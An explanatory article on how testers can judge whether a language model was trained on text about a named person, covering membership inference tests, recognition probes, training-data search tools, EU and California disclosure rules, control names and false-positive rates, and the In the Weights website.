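# Testing whether a language model has seen a named person: recognition probes and membership inference

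## What it means for a language model to have seen a person

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages, books and code, which name millions of people. Some are famous, but far more are named only because they did something like win a school prize or post a question on a forum. People usually can't check whether the documents name them, because the companies behind the leading models seldom publish their training data. An outsider can instead test the finished model and try to infer from its output what the data contained.

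People often say that these tests check whether a model "has seen" a person. The phrase covers several different claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. Knowing what training does to a page helps distinguish these claims.

### From text to weights

Training begins by splitting text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, point out how much a model can learn from predicting the next token. A model that has learned to continue "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" with "Virginia Woolf" has learned a fact about literature without anyone entering it as a fact. Models learn facts about private people in the same way.

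The measure of how well the model predicted a text is the loss. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ it is

L(x) = −(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04. Perfect prediction would give zero. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. A low value means that the text came as little surprise.

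After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in most current models, that turn input tokens into probabilities. When training ends, the developer keeps the weights, and the model runs without a copy of the documents. Anything that remains of a page is stored in the same weights that every other page also changed.

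Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) observe in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model would, in principle, reach the lowest possible loss by memorizing every continuation in its training data. Large models don't get close to that on average. For GPT-2, the OpenAI model they studied, the loss on training text was only about 10% lower than on text it hadn't been trained on. But GPT-2 could reproduce some passages word for word, so the average loss doesn't show whether it memorized a particular page.

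This first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which simply continues text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Mueller and Gao (2026), in their Boston University lecture slides *Post-training*, describe its purpose as making a trained model more helpful or better at following instructions. In one common form, instruction tuning, developers continue training on example requests paired with suitable responses. The examples can include requests that the assistant should decline, such as questions about private individuals. So post-training can change what a model will output about a person without adding or removing any pages about them in the training data.

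### Four claims about one person

Orla Venstrup does not exist. Suppose, though, that she tunes pianos in a small town, that a local newspaper once ran a profile of her, and that for ten years she has given advice on a piano-repair forum under the username "feltandwire". Somebody who says that a model has seen Orla may mean any of these:

- (a) a text naming her was in the training data;
- (b) her own writing was in the training data;
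- (c) the weights hold facts tied to her name;
- (d) the product built on the model will state such facts when a user asks.

If the newspaper profile was in the data, (a) is true, and it may be the only one that is. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested what models retain from a page by adding invented biographies to the pretraining data of models trained for the study. The researchers randomly chose whether each biography appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Biographies that appeared once were almost impossible to distinguish by their loss from those left out. In a separate run, the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, and the final model had not memorized them. The models also retained some kinds of detail, such as occupations and email addresses, differently from others, so a model might retain Orla's trade but not her birthplace from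 the same article.

Theory also supports this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could have trained on Orla's birthday and still give a different date in a fluent sentence.

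Thousands of her forum posts could be in the data without the name "Orla Venstrup" appearing once, which would make (b) true and (a) false. Even when a name is attached to the writing, a model can link the two only weakly. Wei and colleagues also planted chat logs under random usernames, each log reflecting a made-up personality. Asked to match a username to the right personality out of ten, the models did little better than chance, although they had memorized the logs. Some of the link was evidently in the weights, but only the reverse question revealed it. Given the personality, their largest model picked the right username 34% of the time for chats it had seen 64 times, compared with 10% by chance.

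A model can also answer correctly about Orla without having trained on a page that contains the answer. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave multilingual models a person's name and had them complete the email address. Roughly 80% of the successful completions used common public domains, especially Gmail, and followed the usual patterns for building an address from a name. The models also completed addresses correctly for people outside the training data. They recovered a few Russian phone numbers, but in every case the prompt included an email address containing the digits. When the researchers counted only prompts that revealed little about the answer, recovery fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages. They concluded that real memorization of such data is rare. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so that conclusion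 may not hold for the most capable models, but those models should be even better at guessing.

Choi and Mireshghallah make the same distinction in *Safety in LLMs* with a medical example. An insurer knows that Alice smokes, reads a trial showing that smoking causes cancer, and raises her premium. It could do this even if she took no part in the trial, so none of her data has leaked. Her data has leaked, however, if the insurer works out from the trial's tables that she was in the cancer group.

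Namesakes can confuse a test of claim (c). The weights may hold a lot of information about an Orla Venstrup who rows for her university, and a careless tester could mistake it for a trace of the piano tuner.

Either of (c) and (d) can be true without the other. Post-training may lead an assistant to decline a question whose answer is in the weights. A product with web search may describe Orla's whole career from her website even when the weights contain nothing about her.

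### Two tests and their errors

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. The tester must already have the text. A tester could use the newspaper profile to test whether a text naming Orla was in the data, or her forum posts to test whether her own writing was. Neither result would establish whether the model can produce anything about her.

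A recognition probe is a question that tests whether a model can identify a named person from its weights alone, such as "Who is Orla Venstrup?" with web search off. The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are* describes a public site that automates such questions across several models. The probe is meant to test (c), the facts tied to the name, but the tester sees only (d), what the product will state. A correct, specific answer is much stronger evidence about the weights than a blank is, and the planted biographies suggest why. When the prompt contained most of a biography, one of Wei and colleagues' models supplied the missing detail almost every time after 16 copies. Accuracy dropped considerably when the prompt contained only the name.

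Most membership tests compute a score for the text and compare it with a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss on the text, and Choi and Mireshghallah show its weakness with three sentences about a Mr. Smith. The model's loss is 2 on a sentence saying he has a fever, 3 on one about diabetes and 7 on one giving his exact dose of a drug. The fever sentence looks most like training text because it has the lowest loss, but any model would give a sentence like that a low loss. A second model, called the reference model, gives losses of 3, 4 and 10. Subtracting these from the first model's losses leaves −1, −1 and −3, so the dosage sentence now looks most like training text.

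Any threshold makes two kinds of error. In a made-up example, five members (texts that were in the training data) have losses of 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.3, and five non-members have losses of 2.2, 2.7, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.6.

| Flag a text if its loss is below | Members flagged | True-positive rate | Non-members flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
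| 2.5 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 3.1 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A looser threshold raises both. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The ten texts make 25 pairs of a member and a non-member, and the member has the lower loss in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19/25, or 0.76.

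On the planted biographies, Wei and colleagues' loss test reached an AUC of 0.54 for texts inserted once, 0.65 for four copies, 0.90 for 16 and 1.0 for 64. Luo and colleagues ran eight membership tests on texts containing email addresses and got averages between 0.50 and 0.60. That range slightly overstates the tests' performance, because the researchers flipped any result below 0.5, so that 0.45 would count as 0.55.

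Mireshghallah, in *Membership Inference Attacks and Contextual Integrity for Language*, suggests two reasons for such weak results on pretraining data. Training on a text only once leaves little trace in the model. The line between member and non-member is also blurred, since an article outside the data may share long runs of words with one inside it. If the training data included three newspapers' reprints of Orla's profile, each with small changes, it is not obvious whether a fourth version should count as a member.

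A test can have a respectable AUC and still be too weak to support an accusation. An accusation requires a threshold at which false positives are very rare, and the test may detect few real members at that threshold. Mireshghallah reports that one attack on a version of GPT-2 with extra training on news articles caught 1.73% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 0.29% at a rate of 0.01%. If a test misses a text at such a threshold, that is almost no evidence about whether the text was in the training data.

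### Early history

Both lines of work are older than chatbots. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace membership inference to genomics, where researchers showed that published statistics could reveal whether a particular genome was in a database. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied it to classifiers, programs that sort records into categories. They trained imitation models on data they controlled, learned how such models respond to familiar and unfamiliar records, and used those patterns to test whether records had been used to train models built with commercial services. On retail purchase records, their median accuracy was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's. They noted that membership alone can be sensitive, because if a hospital trained a model on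 patients with one disease, being in the data would reveal the diagnosis. Four years later, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce its training text. Of 1,800 candidate outputs, 604 were memorized. Of those, 46 contained individuals' names, not counting news, and 32 contained contact details, 16 of them for private individuals.

### What the tester can get at

Those early attacks relied on more access than an ordinary chatbot gives its users. Shokri and colleagues called their setting "black-box", but their attacker received the model's full list of probabilities for each record. Carlini and colleagues used the same term for an attacker who could compute the probability of any text. A chatbot user may therefore be unable to use a method that a paper calls "black-box".

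A tester who sees only the model's text answers can run recognition probes, repeat and rephrase them, and try to get the model to complete a known passage. The tester can't run the standard membership tests, because they require the model's loss on a chosen text.

A tester can run those tests if the service returns token probabilities for text that the tester supplies. Probabilities for the model's own answer don't give the loss of Orla's profile, but they show whether "piano" was a close second when the model answered "violin".

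A tester with the full weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model, can do all of this without the product's filters and hidden instructions. The tester can also inspect the network's internal activity, train the model further and, if the developer has released the base model too, compare behavior before and after post-training. The download usually doesn't include a list of the training documents. Wu and Cao define "white-box" access to include the whole training set, but they note that someone who has the training set doesn't need to infer membership.

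Web search and stored chat memory must be off at every level. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes only the context, meaning the text the model is working from, and the activity it sets off in the network, not the weights. Search results and notes saved from earlier chats also enter through the context. If Orla asks about herself from her own account and the reply mentions pianos, that detail may come from an earlier chat. A fresh session with both features off removes the most obvious contamination, though a closed product may still prepend a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user never sees. The question also must not give away the answer, as "What is the piano tuner Orla Venstrup known for?" does.

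## Setting up a test whose right answers are known

A score from a recognition probe or a membership test means little until somebody has tried the test on names known to be in the training data or absent from it. The tester measures the true-positive rate on the names that are present and the false-positive rate on those that are absent. Finding names that are present usually requires access to the data, which few developers give. Absent names are easier to get because the tester can invent them.

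### Searching published training data

A few developers publish the text their models learned from. The best-known of these models are the OLMo family, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Anyone can check whether that text mentions an Orla Venstrup, but it runs to trillions of tokens, so an ordinary search would take far too long.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made such searches fast with a suffix array, a list of every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. If the words of "Orla tunes pianos while Orla sings" are numbered 1 to 6, the sorted list is 5 (Orla sings), 1 (Orla tunes pianos…), 3 (pianos while…), 6 (sings), 2 (tunes…), 4 (while…). Both occurrences of "Orla" are now next to each other, so the program can count them by finding where that block begins and ends. To find each edge, it looks at the middle of the list, discards the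 half that can't contain the edge, and repeats. About 40 steps are enough for a list of 1.4 trillion positions.

The index takes 7 bytes of storage per token, or about 10 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens. Once it is built, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. The researchers indexed Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4, four open collections totaling about 5 trillion tokens, and put a search page online. The engine can also combine phrases, so a tester can search for documents that contain "piano" and either "Orla Venstrup" or "O. Venstrup".

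*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index to find passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, from pretraining through post-training, in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

OLMoTrace is less useful for establishing whether a name is in the data. If the model writes nothing about Orla, there is nothing to trace. The tool keeps only about one matching passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, preferring long passages with unusual words, and retrieves at most ten documents for each. It also rejects passages with a period in the middle, so "O. Venstrup" can't match as a unit. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A tester compiling a list of known cases should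 search the data for the name directly.

### What a count leaves out

Suppose a search for "Orla Venstrup" returns 14 hits. Nine are about the university rower, three are copies of the piano tuner's newspaper profile on different sites, and two are lists of names that could refer to either woman. The 14 hits therefore include only one text that is clearly about the tuner, in three copies. The number of copies is worth recording, because the planted biographies in the *Hubble* study showed how much repetition matters.

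The same search misses any page that calls her "O. Venstrup", "Venstrup, Orla" or "the town's piano tuner", and any page that misspells her surname or writes it in another alphabet. Her forum posts need a separate search for "feltandwire". Exact matching fails in similar ways on other kinds of text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on computer code whose variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because every changed name split the matching passage.

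A count of zero therefore shows only that one spelling doesn't occur in one collection, and that collection may differ from what the model trained on. Developers filter, deduplicate and sample documents before training, so a page in C4 or in Common Crawl, the nonprofit web archive that many datasets draw on, may not have been in a particular model's training data. The search has to cover the final data for the exact model under test. Even then, some names will remain unclear after the tester has tried the variants and read the hits, and leaving those out is better than guessing.

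### Personal data in scraped datasets

Audits give some idea of how much private detail scraped datasets hold. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images gathered from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2022. Because the dataset pairs images with text, their numbers don't carry over directly to the text that language models train on, but their method is still instructive.

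The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million image-caption pairs, and used software to read any text in the images. They ran Presidio, a Microsoft program for detecting names, addresses, identity numbers and similar information. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images. Many of its detections were wrong. For example, it labeled random digits as account numbers. The researchers therefore used Presidio to select material, which they checked by eye. They found credit cards, passports, driver's licenses and children's birth certificates.

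For résumés, a keyword search produced 3,770 candidates, and 3,634 of the images still downloaded. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't plainly fake. For 168 of the 805, the researchers found a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page under the same name that matched on at least three details, such as middle name, job title or graduation year. They estimated from this that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents, allowing for sampling error. Most of the 168 came from image-hosting sites, so a person who checks only her own pages could easily miss a copy. A tester could also use the three-detail rule to decide whether a search hit concerns Orla or a namesake.

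The dataset's download script blurs faces that have already been detected. To see how many it misses, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random samples and inspected the 1,445 images in which only the second detector had found a face. Of these, 59.1% contained real human faces, which is about 0.85% of the sample. The researchers estimate that the script leaves faces unblurred in at least 100 million images in the full dataset. They treat their figures as lower bounds, partly because their text searches covered only English.

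They also found that 21.4% of the image links no longer worked in April 2025, although all of them had worked when the curators compiled the dataset two years earlier. Developers who download the same dataset at different times may therefore train on different data, and a search of a recent copy can miss something an earlier model learned from.

### What developers of closed models disclose

Closed models come with no searchable index of their training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. Providers must name the large public datasets and the crawlers they used, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. They needn't disclose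 specific data or works. The AI Office, which enforces the rule, will check whether a summary is complete but not whether specific content went into training. The Commission recommends that providers voluntarily answer rights holders' requests about domains outside the list, but this recommendation concerns protected works rather than people.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little one person can learn from such a document. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text from sources including Common Crawl, its own crawler and, subject to privacy settings, users' ChatGPT conversations. Common Crawl publishes many dated crawls, and OpenAI doesn't specify which it used. Where the template asks for domain names, OpenAI gives categories such as "community and general-interest sites", which may or may not cover a piano-repair forum. It also filters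 the data "to reduce personal information" but doesn't describe what the filter removes. Even if Orla found her newspaper profile in every release of Common Crawl, she couldn't tell whether the filter had removed it.

Other providers are no more specific. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a survey by the AI Accountability Lab, covers the summaries that researchers could find by August 7, 2026. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without giving a version, and none listed the websites they had crawled. The summaries may become more specific. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports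 that the office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24. But even a complete list of domains wouldn't settle Orla's case, because it wouldn't show which pages of a newspaper's site the provider kept.

California has a similar law, with similar results so far. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data only in general terms in their first filings. Anthropic states in its notice on model training that it may obtain personal data from freely available web pages collected by its crawler, ClaudeBot. Someone with a public web page can infer from this only that her data might be in the training set.

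### Choosing control names

A tester who can't see the training data can be sure it includes someone only if that person is so widely documented that they could hardly be missing. Such people are not representative of people like Orla. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, software tools and other subjects. They counted a subject as recognized if the model gave a correct, specific fact that the question hadn't supplied. Nearly every model recognized winners of the Nobel Prize, but on average only 12% recognized a given gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A test that detects almost all laureates may therefore miss nearly all piano tuners. Testing an open model of similar size on people with about as many documents as Orla gives a better, though still rough, estimate of the true-positive rate.

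As examples of absent names, Li and Shi invented 41 people and artifacts. They checked that Google returned nothing for the names, described them in the questions the same way as the real subjects, and prepared a fictional answer sheet for each. The models got credit for recognizing them about 1% of the time, mostly because of smaller open-weight models, which more often make up a fluent biography. Four invented research papers scored higher, at 6%, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what the paper is about. Control questions should therefore contain the same hints as the real question, so if the question about Orla mentions pianos, they should too.

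The names themselves also need to resemble hers:

- **Language.** A model may guess a country from a surname and a likely city from the country. If it guesses right about Orla, only controls from the same language will show how easy the guess was.
- **Rarity.** "Emma Larsen" is no control, because many real women have that name. A string that looks like no name at all is no better, since a model may decline it more readily than a plausible rare name. An ordinary first name with a rare surname comes closest to "Orla Venstrup".
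- **Apparent gender.** A model that guesses an occupation may guess differently for men and women. Orla is a woman's name in Ireland and a man's in Denmark, so her controls should include both.

Software that guesses gender from first names can give misleading results. When Li and Shi used it to compare recognition of men and women, it couldn't classify most Chinese and Korean names, so those people were left out of the comparison. A tester should assign the apparent gender for such names by hand.

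Real people who became known only after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its data ends, make more natural controls than invented people. But some may already appear in the data. A village councillor first elected last month, for example, may have appeared in school sports results for years. OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 has a long list of authors. Models with earlier cutoffs can't have trained on that list, but they still recognized the people on it about 5% of the time, presumably because some already had a public record. Searching open datasets would help weed out such cases.

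The cutoff can also be vague. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that its crawling ended in May 2026 but that the latest data is from August 6, 2026. A control who became known in June might therefore be in the training data.

Comparing an older model with a newer one doesn't settle much either. Average recognition of the people who wrote a December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was 1% in models with earlier cutoffs and 12% in models with later ones. This increase isn't good evidence of the report's effect, because the newer models recognized more people in general. Over the same split, recognition of subjects who had been known all along rose by 35 percentage points. Membership tests have a related problem when the members and non-members come from different periods.

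### Fixing the threshold first

Suppose a tester asks a model about each name ten times and counts the answers that match a prepared fact sheet. The tester starts with 200 control names, whose fact sheets are invented, and gets these made-up results:

| Flag a name if it gets | Controls flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more matches | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| 2 or more matches | 12 of 200 | 6% |
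| 3 or more matches | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| 4 or more matches | 1 of 200 | 0.5% |

A tester who will accept a false-positive rate of at most 1% sets the threshold at four matches. Orla then gets three, which is below the threshold, and four controls did as well as she did. The tester may still be tempted to lower the threshold to three, because three matches can seem like a lot for a piano tuner. Writing down the question, the model's settings, the scoring rule and the threshold before testing anyone guards against this.

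The number of controls limits how low a false-positive rate the tester can claim. If a test flags none of n absent names, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 41 names that Li and Shi invented, that limit is about 7% for any single model. Their average over 36 models is steadier, but a tester usually wants to know about one model. Supporting a claim of 1% takes about 300 controls with no false flags. These should not include controls used to choose the threshold, because reusing those makes the threshold look better than it is.

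The threshold also applies only to one model and one way of grading. Li and Shi had three models grade the same 538 answers. Gemini graded 57% of them as showing recognition, Claude 58%, and GPT-5.1 only 42%. A tester who changes the grader or moves to a newer version of the model has to run the controls again.

### How often a flag is right

Even a test with few false positives can produce mostly wrong flags if few of the people tested are in the data. Take 1,000 names, of which 50 are present, and a test with a true-positive rate of 60%:

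| | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Present names flagged, of 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Absent names flagged, of 950 | about 47 | 9 or 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 39% | 76% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, most of the people the test flags are not in the data. In general,

P(present | flagged) = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the base rate (the share of tested names that are present), t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. With b = 0.05, t = 0.6 and f = 0.05, this is 0.03 / 0.0775, or 39%.

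The right-hand column somewhat overstates the test's performance, because a stricter threshold usually misses more of the names that are in the data. If lowering the false-positive rate to 1% also lowered the true-positive rate to 30%, the test would flag 15 names correctly and 9 or 10 incorrectly, so about 61% of flags would be correct. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a name is not in the data. With the looser threshold, 20 of the roughly 920 unflagged names are in the data, so an unflagged person's chance of being present falls from 5% to about 2%.

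The base rate is the hardest of the three numbers to get. For an open model, the tester can draw a sample of people in Orla's position, such as tradespeople with one profile in a local paper, and search the training data for them. For a closed model, the tester has to guess, so it is more honest to work out the result for several base rates. If half the names were present instead of one in 20, 92% of the flags from the test with the 5% false-positive rate would be correct. Orla's profile has been on a newspaper's public website for years, so her base rate is higher than that of a name picked from a phone book, and the same flag is stronger evidence in her case.

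## Asking a model who a person is

The result of a recognition probe such as "Who is Orla Venstrup?" depends on the model's weights, the wording of the question, and what the tester counts as a correct reply. Two public projects from the summer of 2026 made nearly opposite choices about wording and scoring. The website In the Weights sends models only a name and collects the identities they return, each with a confidence number. NameRank, the score used in Li and Shi's study, adds a short description to the name and relies on checked facts instead of stated confidence.

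### Wording the question

A tester can offer the model several answers to choose from or let it write its own. Multiple choice is easy to grade, and it can reveal faint knowledge, as it did when models picked planted usernames from a list of ten. Its weakness is guessing. Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, tested 17 models on 549 computer science papers, using questions with one right option and three or four wrong ones. Scores averaged around 0.35 to 0.40, when picking at random would give 0.20 to 0.25. If a model picks at random whenever it doesn't know, the share it really knows is

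k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

where s is the score and m the number of options. A score of 0.375 then means real knowledge of about 17% of the answers with four options, or 22% with five. This is only a rough conversion, because Shen and colleagues also gave half credit for some answers.

The wrong options can also reveal the answer. When asking who wrote a paper, Shen and colleagues used prominent researchers in the same field as the wrong options. A model could rule out the names it associated with other work and choose the correct author without ever having encountered that person.

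A model is less likely to pass an open question by luck, because it has to produce the fact itself. Any fact about Orla counts, so a model that retained only one detail can still pass. However, somebody has to check a paragraph of prose.

The tester next chooses whether to describe the person. A bare name gives the model no hints, but the model may answer about a namesake, the university rower instead of the piano tuner. Li and Shi therefore add a role, an employer and a field, as in "a professor of mathematics at MIT", and leave out works, dates and achievements. The description separates namesakes but also helps the model make safe guesses. Any model told that Orla tunes pianos can write that she has a good ear and visits customers at home. A careful tester can ask both ways, in separate sessions, starting with the bare name.

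The NameRank question also includes an instruction to answer "unknown" if the model doesn't recognize the subject, which gives it an alternative to inventing a biography. A model that abstains readily may answer "unknown" even when it could have given a correct fact about the person. Many models don't use the option often enough. About a third of the 128,349 answers other than "unknown" contained nothing that earned credit.

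### Repeating the question and grading the answers

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model mentions a correct, specific fact about Orla in 20% of its answers, asking ten times will produce that fact at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But repetition also makes a lucky guess more likely. If a model that knows nothing about Orla guesses such a fact in 2% of its answers, ten answers will include at least one lucky guess 18% of the time. These calculations assume that the answers are independent, and they often aren't. A model may make the same wrong guess every time, so a consistent answer isn't necessarily correct.

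Li and Shi asked each model about each subject once and averaged over 36 models. That works well for comparing groups, but a single verdict about one person is much less reliable. When they repeated part of the study with four wordings of the question, the overall recognition rate stayed between 0.50 and 0.53, but two wordings led to different verdicts for the same subject and model 9 to 10% of the time. Asking in Chinese instead of English changed no group's average by more than 0.04, but it raised the scores of a few little-known Chinese researchers by as much as 0.14, or about five models out of 36. If most of the text about Orla is in Danish, the tester should ask in Danish as well.

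Grading thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so Li and Shi had a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, grade them and gave it a fact sheet on each subject. The grader gave no credit for information supplied in the question, for facts that are easy to guess, such as nationality or an employer that the name suggests, or for general praise. It could use its own knowledge to reject any claim, but it could credit only claims it could verify.

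That rule denies credit to plausible inventions, but it can also deny credit to correct answers about private people like Orla. If a model correctly mentions that she once built boats and the fact sheet leaves this out, the grader can't confirm it and gives the answer no credit. For a private person, the fact sheet therefore has to be as complete as the tester can make it.

A cheaper method uses software to measure how similar the answer and the fact sheet are in meaning. Li and Shi found that no similarity threshold could separate answers showing recognition from other answers that weren't refusals. The two groups averaged 0.88 and 0.80, and their scores overlapped too much. A made-up biography of a computer scientist resembles the real one because both are about computer science.

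Recognition rates depend on which model grades the answers. Li and Shi describe GPT-5.1 as fairly uniformly stricter than Gemini, and both graders ranked the groups in the same order. But the recognition rate for computer science faculty fell from 58% with Gemini to 28% with GPT-5.1, while the rate for named machine-learning methods fell only from 95% to 77%. The grader's strictness therefore seems to matter more for people of middling fame than for things that nearly every model knows.

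### In the Weights

Thomas Dimson and Joey Flynn, who joined OpenAI when it bought their design startup, released In the Weights in June 2026 after leaving the company. According to TechCrunch's *In the Weights is your new AI-centric vanity search*, Dimson thought people who used to search for themselves on Google would now want to know what language models output about them.

beSpacific's *Are You In the Weights*, a blog post, reproduces the site's own description of its method. The site sends a name to 13 models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B, with about a billion parameters, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It asks each one who the person is and requests up to ten candidates, each with a short description and a confidence. Software then clusters similar descriptions, so that "piano tuner" from one model and "piano technician" from another count as the same person. Each cluster gets a strength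 score, which averages how strongly the models recognized the person and adds a bonus for the number of models that did.

The Decoder saw a top leaderboard score of 996, for names like Mozart and Taylor Swift. Two of its writers scored 175 and 262. TechCrunch's reporter scored 641, which put him in the top 6% of names.

Asking for several candidates is a sensible way to handle namesakes, because the model can list Orla the tuner even if it ranks Orla the rower above her. But asking for up to ten people may also encourage a model to fill the list. Clustering the models' answers adds other errors. The software may count two people if one model describes Orla as a tuner and another as a forum contributor. If three models invent a Danish piano teacher with her name, the software may merge them into one person and add a bonus because the models agree.

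TechCrunch reported that the critic Anthony Moser called the site "literally the same as asking 13 chatbots to tell you about yourself". That fairly describes the evidence behind any one score, though asking all 13 the same question also makes it possible to compare the models. Dimson and Flynn tell visitors that being in the weights means their existence "was deemed important" in creating the AI, which is harder to defend. Training involves no judgment of importance. It only lowers the loss, so a widely copied police report can leave a stronger trace than a respected career.

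### Confidence and invented people

A model generates a confidence score of 85 the same way it generates the description beside it, by predicting tokens. It doesn't count documents or check facts in the process. To test whether the score is reliable, a tester would have to collect many answers with a score of 85 and see whether about 85% of them are correct. A model that passes such a check is well calibrated. Its average confidence doesn't show this, because a model that put 90 beside every name would have a high average even if its descriptions were all wrong.

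Li and Shi ran a related test on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed each model 3,350 pairs of subjects, asked which of the two it knew more about, and used its choices to rank the subjects. Each ranking correlated moderately with the number of models, out of 36, that recognized each subject. The rank correlations were 0.53 to 0.61, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The three rankings correlated much more closely with one another, at about 0.90. Among subjects that a model demonstrably knew, its ranking had almost no relation to how well it had answered questions about them.

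Li and Shi conclude that the models were reporting general fame instead of examining their own knowledge. The evidence that the models weren't examining their own knowledge is weaker, because the measure of how well a model answered came from a single reply and depended on what the fact sheet happened to include. The models did better when one of the two subjects was invented and they knew the other, choosing the invented one only once in 684 pairs. But Li and Shi didn't run this test on small models, which had produced most of the false recognitions of their invented names.

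Users of In the Weights have published many strange results, some of which appear in Tech Stackups' *Show HN*, a collection of comments from the forum Hacker News. One commenter reported that Llama 3.2 1B listed him as an actor in "The Big Lebowski" and in "The Big Lebowski 2", a film that doesn't exist. The site also listed him as a chemist and educator. A real chemist, Henry Cecil McBay, shared his surname, so a model had probably attached the chemist's career to the commenter's first name. A software engineer found details that could only have come from his own life, mixed with startups he had never heard of and a company whose name included a random word from his blog.

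Answers that mix true and false details, like the one about the engineer, are easy to misread. The true details suggest the weights held something about him, even though most of the biography was false. A grader that looks for one verified fact would count the answer as recognition, but one that judges the whole biography might not. The tester should record the false claims separately so that a single true detail doesn't make them seem credible.

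A claim that looks invented may also be true of a namesake. As another commenter pointed out, a rugby player called John Doe is a hallucination only if no rugby player has that name. Coles (2026), in *Are You in The Weights?*, found several other people called Peter Coles under his entry, some of whom seemed completely fictitious. A reader of his blog got a namesake, supposedly a professor of astrophysics at Leicester, but couldn't find him on the university's website. This is good evidence that Leicester has no such professor now, though he could have left or the model could have the wrong university. Proving that nobody fits a description is usually much harder than showing that the person under test doesn't.

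### An experiment with 291 people

In June 2026, heterodoxjedi shared an independent experiment in a *Show HN* post on Hacker News that ran 291 real people through In the Weights. The write-up, *Who's in the weights?*, uses the 13 confidence numbers behind each person's strength score. The sample was chosen to range from household names to very obscure people and was neither random nor representative, so its averages don't show how likely a model is to know an ordinary person.

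For the same 291 people, one model's average confidence was about 90 and another's was about 18. Whether a borderline person counts as being in the weights could therefore depend on which model the tester chose. For example, some models reported high confidence about who one Georgian judoka was, while several reported little or none.

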